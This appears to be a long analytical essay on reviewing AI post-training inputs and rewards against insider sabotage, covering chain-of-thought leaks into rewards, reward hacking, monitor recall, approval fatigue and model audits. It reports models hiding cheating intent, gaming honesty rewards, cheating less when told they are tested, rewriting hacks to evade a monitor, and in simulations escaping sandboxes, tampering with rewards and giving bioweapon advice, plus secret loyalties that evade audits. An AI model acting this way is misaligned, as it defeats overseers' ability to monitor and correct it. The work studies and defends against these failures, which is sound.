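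They can then remove one sentence of the instructions at a time, score the answers again and list the people whose answers gain or lose most. With 40 sentences and 5,000 answers, this takes 200,000 gradings, plus 5,000 with the full instructions. Software can do all the grading, and a person needs to read only the largest changes.

The test cannot establish the author's motive, since a cautious lawyer might have suggested the same sentence. The reviewer can propose wording that achieves the honest purpose without the side effect, such as "State who made each allegation and how the case ended." Most honest authors would probably accept that. If an author objects to every alternative, the reviewer should ask why they need the original wording.

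### What the grader receives

Reviewers also need to know which text reaches the grader. Many safety researchers want to keep the model's chain of thought out of the reward because people read it for signs of bad intentions. If a model loses points for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

An error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. It occurred in graphical interface tasks, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which could have rewarded the model for reasoning that merely looked good.

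The problem was also more persistent than Anthropic first thought. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's August 2026 estimates of the share of each model's training episodes that had exposed reasoning. They were 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Mythos Preview figure is below the original 8%, possibly because Anthropic counted differently, but thezvi describes all of these numbers as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed before it discovered more. According to the investor news site Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

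Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after an earlier, smaller leak in Opus 4.6. It estimated that noticing the larger leak in that generation of models should have taken only a few hours of work. Its main concern was what such errors imply for more powerful models. If a company cannot be confident that training went as planned, its safety assessments may be wrong too, and the risk grows as AI agents take over more of the work. Redwood added in Anthropic's defence that the company's safety case relied little on reading the model's reasoning, so these errors need not reflect how carefully it handled more central safeguards.

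Redwood proposed a simple test for leaks of a model's written reasoning into the reward code. Software would take random training transcripts, change only the reasoning, and score them again. If the reward code never receives the reasoning, the scores should not change.

An AI grader may give slightly different scores to identical text, so the test needs repeats. Suppose its scores normally vary by 0.5 points. With 25 gradings of the original and 25 of the altered version, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

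√(0.5²/25 + 0.5²/25) ≈ 0.14

A change of half a point would then be about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to occur by chance. If the company tests thousands of transcripts, it should raise the threshold or retest the transcripts that exceed it.

Inserting "I can't solve this, so I'll copy the expected answer" into the reasoning would probably affect the score from a grader that receives it, whereas replacing one routine calculation with another might not. A grader could still receive the reasoning and ignore it in every transcript tested, so reviewers should also read a sample of the grader's exact inputs. They can also alter other information that should not affect the score, such as the user's name or country, and check whether the score changes.

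In 2025 OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and, as a test, penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention but often went on cheating, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. In October 2026 Google described the same thing happening by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less openly but still took them.

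The evidence from Anthropic is less direct. Anthropic tested whether models could complete a secret side task without a monitor detecting it. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. According to thezvi, by August Anthropic thought the leak had substantially reduced how well people could monitor this model through its reasoning, but the company saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

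### Scoring good and bad responses

When the reward comes from a neural network, reviewers need to test it as well as read the code. A reward model has no instructions to inspect, and an AI grader may apply its instructions in unexpected ways. Reviewers can test both by writing responses of known quality and checking whether the scores rank them correctly.

For each environment, the set of test responses might contain a correct answer, a confident wrong answer, an empty answer and an attempt to edit the scoring files. It should also include pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the answer agrees with the user or which of two companies it recommends. The reviewers should rank the responses before they see the scores. Otherwise they may find reasons to agree with the grader.

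Responses that reviewers write themselves cover only the tricks they can think of. To find others, reviewers can let the current model attempt each task many times and read the highest-scoring attempts, because training will reinforce these most strongly. They can also ask another model to get the highest possible score by any means. A high score on a difficult task may be genuine, so reviewers have to check whether the model completed the task.

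This check can still miss rare tricks. If the model finds a trick once in 10,000 attempts, 200 trial attempts have only a 2% chance of including it. A run with 100,000 attempts at similar tasks would produce it about ten times at the starting rate, and each success would make it more common.

A model may also behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Trial attempts should therefore use exactly the prompt that the training run will use, with no mention of a review.

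### How rewards combine

Reward signals that each look reasonable can combine to reward behavior that nobody wants. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. After the update was released on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its account of the incident the following week, OpenAI said it had made several changes that each seemed beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model's results on standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy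 among its release checks and released the model.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the main reward plus w times the user rating.

| Weight w on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 makes flattery the better strategy, even though neither reward has changed, so an insider could make the model more flattering by editing a single number. Reviewers should therefore compare responses using the combined reward and the production weights, and repeat the comparison whenever somebody changes a weight.

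A similar error can happen within one transcript, because the training software also sets how much the model learns from each part. Anthropic built a supervised dataset in which an assistant had already misbehaved and then reported it, to teach the model to admit such behaviour. According to thezvi's account of the August risk report, a bug gave full weight to all of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to confess. When Anthropic placed harmful text at the start of the model's replies, this early version was about twice as likely to continue it as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the error, and the restarted run led to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the bug, because the text was as intended and the mistake was in how the turns were weighted.

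### Watching the run

Once training begins, reviewers can compare the model's behaviour with what they expected when they approved the reward. A sudden jump in an environment's average score may mean the model has found a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The platform can also ask each new checkpoint a fixed set of questions about many people and organisations. If the answers grow steadily warmer towards one of them, that would justify a closer look at the rewards.

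Early in 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In response, Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments. Reviewers who read the honesty reward in advance might not have spotted the problem, because disclaimers are often honest.

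To measure the recall of its monitoring, Anthropic ran one key component on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe problems had they appeared in training. The hacks it missed included a wrong answer that the model stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. The component also failed to reliably detect some attempts that completed only the part of a task that counted towards the score, and it classed one failed trick as inefficient use of a tool.

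Inoculation prompting allowed another hack to escape detection. In this technique, the training prompt explicitly permits a certain shortcut so that the model does not learn that cheating is generally acceptable. Because the prompt permitted the shortcut, the monitor did not flag it. An insider could exploit this by adding a sentence that permits whatever behaviour they want to go unflagged, so changes to these prompts also need full review.

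Anthropic does not use its monitors' flags as a penalty in training, since that could teach the model to avoid detection. Instead, it tries to find and fix the cause, such as a faulty reward. This takes more work than penalizing the flagged attempts, but it keeps the monitor useful for the rest of the run.

When a run contains thousands of environments, finding the cause of a trait can be difficult. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Reviewers would need this information, but the paper was published on 3 December, and it is too early to know how well the method would expose a reward whose designer had hidden its purpose.

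### Anthropic's month-long freeze

A company that checks its environments can still fall behind. Anthropic began building monitoring tools with Claude Sonnet 3.7, after discovering only late in training that the model tended to reward hack. Over successive models, the tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training, but a person still had to judge each flagged environment. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than anyone could fix them.

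The company was also investigating the leaked reasoning, which it traced to several misconfigurations in the software its environments shared. That investigation uncovered other problems caused by years of untidy code. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month.

During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the shared software to make every reward and environment follow an agreed specification, and included technical measures to make accidental training on reasoning less likely. The teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and each repaired environment had to be recertified before it could be used in another training run.

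The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, which means that many faulty environments had entered production despite the earlier checks. Their problems ranged from reward hacks to broken tasks, so the flagged environments were not necessarily all teaching the model something dangerous. The new system also missed some faulty environments, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some valid flags.

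A month without changes is a long delay for a company in a fast-moving industry, and Anthropic might have avoided it by limiting new environments to the number it could review. Recertification is worth copying in any case. It gives reviewers another chance to examine environments that entered production under weaker rules, and code that has changed since its last approval. When the concern is an insider, someone other than the environment's owner should recertify it.

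### Accidents and deliberate tampering

None of these companies reported that the errors were deliberate. But the cases show that a serious mistake in a reward can get past a leading AI company's checks and sometimes affect several models before anyone notices. An insider could exploit this by planting an error that, if found, could be explained as an accidental misconfiguration.

However, the accidents are weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch sabotage. GPT-4o flattered people on many subjects, and users noticed within days. The sentence about court rulings in the Keller example would affect only a small group of questions, and each answer would seem merely cautious. A saboteur can also study the checks and design a change to pass them.

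Anthropic tested deliberate concealment by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. A single attempt lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack would still have counted as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks would no longer have counted as severe.

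Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company does not train its models against the monitor. This reasoning is fair for a model that games its rewards by accident. But an employee who could run the monitor on drafts and read its explanations would be in almost the position the test describes. The company should therefore restrict and log access to the monitor, as it would for a tool that screens datasets.

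Faulty rewards can do serious damage. Anthropic deliberately trained a model about as large as its Opus models on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. But the trained model was pursuing high scores, and Anthropic found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. The experiment does not show that somebody could use rewards to instil lasting loyalty to a particular person.

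There is also some evidence that rewards are not the main source of a model's values. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties the researchers studied in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The finding surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. If it does, an insider would probably do better to tamper with the fine-tuning data than with the rewards, and it would be a mistake for a company to move its reviewers from datasets to rewards.

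## Why reviewers start approving by habit, and how to prevent it

Almost every dataset or reward change that reviewers see will be sound, and they will rightly approve it. After some months, a reviewer may start approving changes without really judging them. This habit can have four causes: too many requests, problems so rare that nobody expects one, the belief that somebody else has checked, and pressure to ship. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. For instance, hiring more reviewers relieves an overload, but tampering stays just as rare, and each reviewer may feel less responsible.

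### Too many requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the tool approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure could reflect good judgement. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

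Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People who approve training data also make a few decisions a day instead of hundreds, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for them. But an approver who reads 200 examples in one sitting makes 200 small judgements, and their attention could fade in much the same way before the end.

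*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a slower decline. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects, and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

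The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habit as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more. I think this is weaker evidence than it looks, since a reviewer with good reason to approve has less to comment on. Other research points the opposite way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

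Overloaded reviewers also read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study of code inspection that measured how often inspectors found errors at three speeds. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The fast readers found about as many errors per hour as the slow ones, but left far more in the code they approved. Some of the difference may be because people read clean code faster. For an approver who has to read a whole grading program, the errors left behind matter most, so speed is dangerous. Speed matters less for an auditor searching a huge dataset for a single tampered example, because reading twice as fast with half the recall gives the same chance of finding it in the same time. The auditor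 then has to use the lower recall in the audit record, or the upper bound on tampering will be too low.

### Problems too rare to expect

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools among other everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

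*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was large on average, though small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished.

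A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer gives each change a suspicion score and rejects any change that scores above a threshold. Scores average 0 for sound changes and 2 for tampered ones, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Tampered changes caught | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in every row. A reviewer who has annoyed ten colleagues by rejecting ten sound changes has good reason to raise the threshold for rejecting a change, and may not notice doing it.

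Someone searching a picture for a gun can recognize it on sight, but a reviewer of training data often has to decide whether something odd counts as a problem at all. The shift in threshold therefore probably carries over to dataset review, but the miss rates from these experiments do not. Tampering by insiders is also likely to be far rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which usually appeared in 2% to 5% of trials.

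### Valid flags that reviewers dismissed

Something like this may already have happened at Anthropic. In August 2026 the company admitted that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed valid flags from its automated monitors as false positives, so flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It did not say how many cases there were or why the reviewers made these mistakes. Overload is one possible cause, since the admission came after the backlog that led to the company's month-long freeze.

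Reviewers also start approving by habit because tampering is rare, and each flag they correctly dismiss makes the next one easier to dismiss. With the screen and the tampering rate in case A, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 98% of the time.

Anthropic responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its systems more precise. Owners often know why an odd-looking task is legitimate, so their help could reduce false flags and give reviewers more reason to take each flag seriously. But an owner who is secretly tampering would explain the task just as fluently, so owners should supply evidence and someone else should decide whether to dismiss the flag.

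### Leaving it to somebody else

A second approver who trusts the first one's verdict adds little, and an automated review can have a similar effect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with an AI-written review beside them. They found more minor problems than without it, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI review had shifted their attention to the issues it mentioned. An approver who starts from an AI summary of a dataset could likewise focus on the formatting faults it lists and not ask why the dataset exists.

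AI agents also leave problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

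The teams chose less safely than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested. So a company cannot assume that a more capable model will make a team either safer or more dangerous.

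Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

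Srinivasan and colleagues also tried adding review by giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, or having the manager approve everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

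The agents were all Claude models, and they were cooperating on a building task, not looking for sabotage. Still, a post-training run has the same structure, with many people and agents each approving one dataset or reward, so it needs one named person responsible for the combined result. The lead in the experiment could edit anything, but in a training run that would create a very powerful insider, so this person should be able to block a run but not change it.

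### Pressure to ship

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged code changes per engineer. Records of 196,212 changes by 802 developers show that the company reached its target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, automated review had overtaken human review in coverage, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

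The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which could mean that the lost human scrutiny had not been catching much or that the automated reviewers had made up for it. The flat rate is weak evidence about sabotage, though, because engineers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and a competent saboteur would avoid causing noticeable faults.

The company was trying to meet an output target, not a launch date, and the study cannot separate the effect of pressure from that of the extra volume. A launch may be worse in one respect, because the work arrives all at once and everyone knows whose objection is delaying the release. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), about how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a reviewer approves everything in launch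 week, a manager should not assume that the reviewer is confident in the data.

### Making each decision worth the reviewer's time

Asking reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions can reduce overload. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of whole plans. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also give people something they can judge, which a prompt for a single command often does not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

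Cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group reviewed each action separately. Another group set standing rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average, but its rate of blocking overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower. Participants in that group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

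A decision can also be too large to review well. A trade article on CM Crossroads about a large study of code review recommends reviewing at most 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, because reviewers find fewer defects per line in longer changes. So a company should not combine forty unrelated edits into one decision. It should let software handle the trivial edits and ask the approver one question about each dataset or reward, such as what it will teach the model and who would benefit. The drawback is that one objection then holds up a whole dataset.

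Reviewers also need a daily limit on close reading. The inspection guidelines in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* allow about two hours for preparing and inspecting a piece of code. Suppose 40 changes a week need full review, and each takes two approvers three hours apiece to read closely. That is 240 hours of reading a week. If nobody reads closely for more than two hours a day, the company needs 24 trained reviewers who spend a quarter of their time on review. When the queue grows, letting it slow down submissions would be better than raising the limit, though some companies will be tempted to raise it because reviewers are expensive. When a launch date is fixed, the company can leave unreviewed datasets out of the run.

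An insider might overload reviewers on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. An author could submit thirty harmless changes on a Friday afternoon, with a tampered one near the end. Capping how many changes each author can have awaiting review would prevent this, though it would sometimes inconvenience productive engineers.

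### Getting an independent judgement

Before approving, a reviewer can spend perhaps five minutes writing two or three sentences on what they opened, what they expect the change to teach the model, and what would have made them reject it. The form should not accept "looks good" as an answer. A reviewer could still paste in an AI's answer, but written reasons give investigators a prediction to compare with how the model turned out.

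The reviewer should record this first judgement before seeing the AI reviewer's findings, just as approvers should not see each other's verdicts. The software then shows the findings, lets the reviewer revise the verdict, and logs both versions. People will spend some time finding faults that the AI would have pointed out immediately, but the company will learn how much the human reviewers add.

Human reviewers may add very little to an automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. I doubt the result would be as lopsided in dataset review, because a hidden slant is less obvious than those dangerous commands were. Still, a company should measure this before it counts a tired human and an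 AI as two layers of protection.

Dismissed flags also need a second look. Suppose reviewers dismiss 1,000 flags in a month, and a colleague rereads 100 of them at random and finds 3 that were valid. The best estimate is that 30 of the 1,000 were valid, with a plausible range of about 10 to 85. At ten minutes a flag, the check takes about 17 hours. The colleague should receive these flags mixed in with new ones, because someone who knows a flag was dismissed will tend to dismiss it again.

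Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' work. Rotation also makes it harder for an author and an approver to become too comfortable with each other. It has drawbacks for specialised material, because a new reviewer may need weeks to understand a complicated environment and will probably defer to the author until then.

### Testing reviewers with planted changes

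A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by slipping known bad changes into their normal work. Airports do this through threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that screeners learn immediately when they have caught a planted image, and that those who fall below a set standard in a month must retrain.

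Suppose a reviewer sees 20 planted changes over several months and misses 4. The estimated recall is 16/20, or 80%. With p as the measured recall and n as the number of planted changes, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true values that fit the result at 95% confidence:

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

With 16 caught out of 20 (p = 0.8, n = 20), the range is 58% to 92%. A reviewer who misses two in five and one who misses fewer than one in ten could both get this score, so ranking colleagues by it would be unfair. With 80 caught out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

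Few reviewers will see 100 planted changes. If a reviewer checks 25 changes a week and 1 in 25 is planted, they will take 20 weeks to produce 20 results. A team of ten produces 20 results in two weeks, so the company can monitor the team's recall much sooner than any individual's. A fall in the team's recall from 80% to 50% during launch month would show within a few weeks, so team recall is a useful warning sign. At this rate, planted changes take up 4% of the reviewers' time, and someone also has to write them and confirm on a small model that they do harm.

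Planted changes may also help reviewers catch more of the real problems. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real target, so a company that plants only insecure code should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing political slant.

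The evidence does not support replacing the second approver with planted changes. Chen and Howe compared two independent readers with a single reader given many planted targets, keeping the total work about equal. Planting raised both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets, though only 14 people did the initial searching. Both experiments also planted far more targets than most companies could manage. A few percent might be enough, since players of the baggage-screening game did well on anything that appeared more than 1% of the time.

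Reviewers should learn promptly whether they caught a planted change. Confirming every correct approval too could backfire, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people still more reluctant to report rare targets. The launch check should keep every planted change out of training, as it should with examples planted to test a screen.

### What approval logs can reveal

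A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose a reviewer handles 2,000 changes in a year, of which 60 contain honest mistakes and 2 contain tampering.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Tampered changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 96.9% | 2 |
| Catches the mistakes but not the tampering | 97.0% | 0 |
| Rejects 62 changes at random | 96.9% | probably 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

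The approval rate reveals a problem only with the last reviewer, and even a 100% rate might be correct in a month when every change is sound. A target for rejections would make reviews worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound changes over trivial faults.

More useful warning signs include:

- an approval that arrives sooner than anyone could have read the material, such as four minutes for a sample of 200 examples
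- an approver who never opened the sample or the scoring code
- the same written reason on many different changes
- a second approval that regularly follows within seconds of the first
- flags dismissed in batches
- less time per change as a launch approaches
- equally quick approval of risky and trivial changes

The time between submission and review can mislead, though. In the study by Yu and colleagues, its median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became rarer, probably because changes waited longer in a queue, not because they got closer attention. The log should therefore record how long the reviewer had the material open and which parts they looked at. An accomplice can leave the material open without reading it, so even this record is only a reason to look further.

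Review counts can also mislead. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated code changes on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. People's comments were often instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code. A training log should therefore separate human judgements from automated ones and from messages that only tell an agent to continue.

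If pay or promotion depends on any of these measures, reviewers will write comments and scroll through files just to score well. The company should instead use the measures to decide whose approvals should be reread and who needs a lighter load. Someone outside the review team should do the rereading, because a team that shares a habit is unlikely to notice it.

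## Reviewing training inputs compared with testing the trained model

A company can look for tampering in the inputs to a training run or in the trained model. In an input review, reviewers look for the tampered example, reward or setting itself. In a model audit, auditors examine the model's behaviour or internals for signs of the tampering's effects.

| | Input review | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
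| What it must find | A bad example, reward or setting, or a suspicious source | A bad behaviour, or traces of one inside the model |
| When it acts | Before the model trains on the material | After training, or at checkpoints along the way |
| What drives the cost | The amount of data and the number of changes | The number of situations in which the model might misbehave |
| How it fails | The tampering looks harmless, or enters by a route that nobody records | Nobody creates the right situation, or the model hides its behaviour |

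The company can leave a tampered file out of the run if reviewers catch it before training. If the effect is found only in an audit of the trained model, the company has already paid for the training and still has to find the cause.

### How auditors test a model

A behavioural audit, also called a black-box audit, uses only what the model writes and does. Auditors can ask the model whether it has a hidden goal, but a model trained to keep the goal secret will usually deny it, so they also try indirect methods. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue. Auditors can also have the model write the user's next message, since training that taught the assistant to keep quiet may not have covered the user's messages. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of this work. An AI agent invents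 scenarios and plays every role except that of the model being tested, and another model scores the transcripts.

An audit of internals, or white-box audit, also uses the model's weights and activations. For example, auditors can train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model is lying. Most outside auditors lack this access and can only query the model, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman.

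A behavioural audit can be quick. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

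Petri's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it got lost in the overall report among thousands of other transcripts. The test was also an easy one, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

### The 2025 auditing game

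Samuel Marks and colleagues gave auditors a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, doing whatever it believed they would score highly, and to conceal this objective. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors had to work out the single objective behind these habits.

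Four teams looked for the model's objective without being told what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

The result does not show that the training data made the difference, because the successful teams also had the weights. One failure is also very little evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team.

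Later experiments with AI auditors give a better idea of what the data contributed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

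Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested auditors without access to the training data. It explains that earlier interpretability tools had helped in this game by letting the auditor trace strange behaviour back to the data behind it. Without the data, an auditor with such tools won less than 3% of the time. A new tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences raised this to between 12% and 15%. The 2025 and 2026 experiments may differ in other ways, so the drop from 13% to under 3% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of removing the data, but it suggests that much of the earlier success depended on having it.

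The game was easier for auditors in one respect, because the model's odd habits appeared in everyday conversation and any of them could prompt an investigation. A narrow secret loyalty might never appear there.

### A loyalty that behavioural audits missed

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested both checks on their secretly loyal models, which encouraged extremist supporters of one politician to act on their views. They gave auditors different amounts of information and tried five fixed methods: direct questions, two kinds of prefill attack, raw text completion, and conversations in which the model wrote both sides.

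| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The activating condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the activating condition | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, and the researchers checked every apparent detection by hand. The first three rows cover 3,150 answers from seven loyal models, none of which revealed the loyalty. The 17% is five of the 30 answers from questioning one model directly. For the three models whose tampered examples the researchers had diluted with ordinary conversations, no method revealed the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30.

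Petri did no better. It scored the loyal models much like untrained ones until the auditor was given both the politician's identity and the condition. With both, 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models showed the loyal behaviour. But the smallest untrained model also looked loyal in 70% of its audits, more often than its loyal counterpart, probably because a weak model will help an extremist with almost anything.

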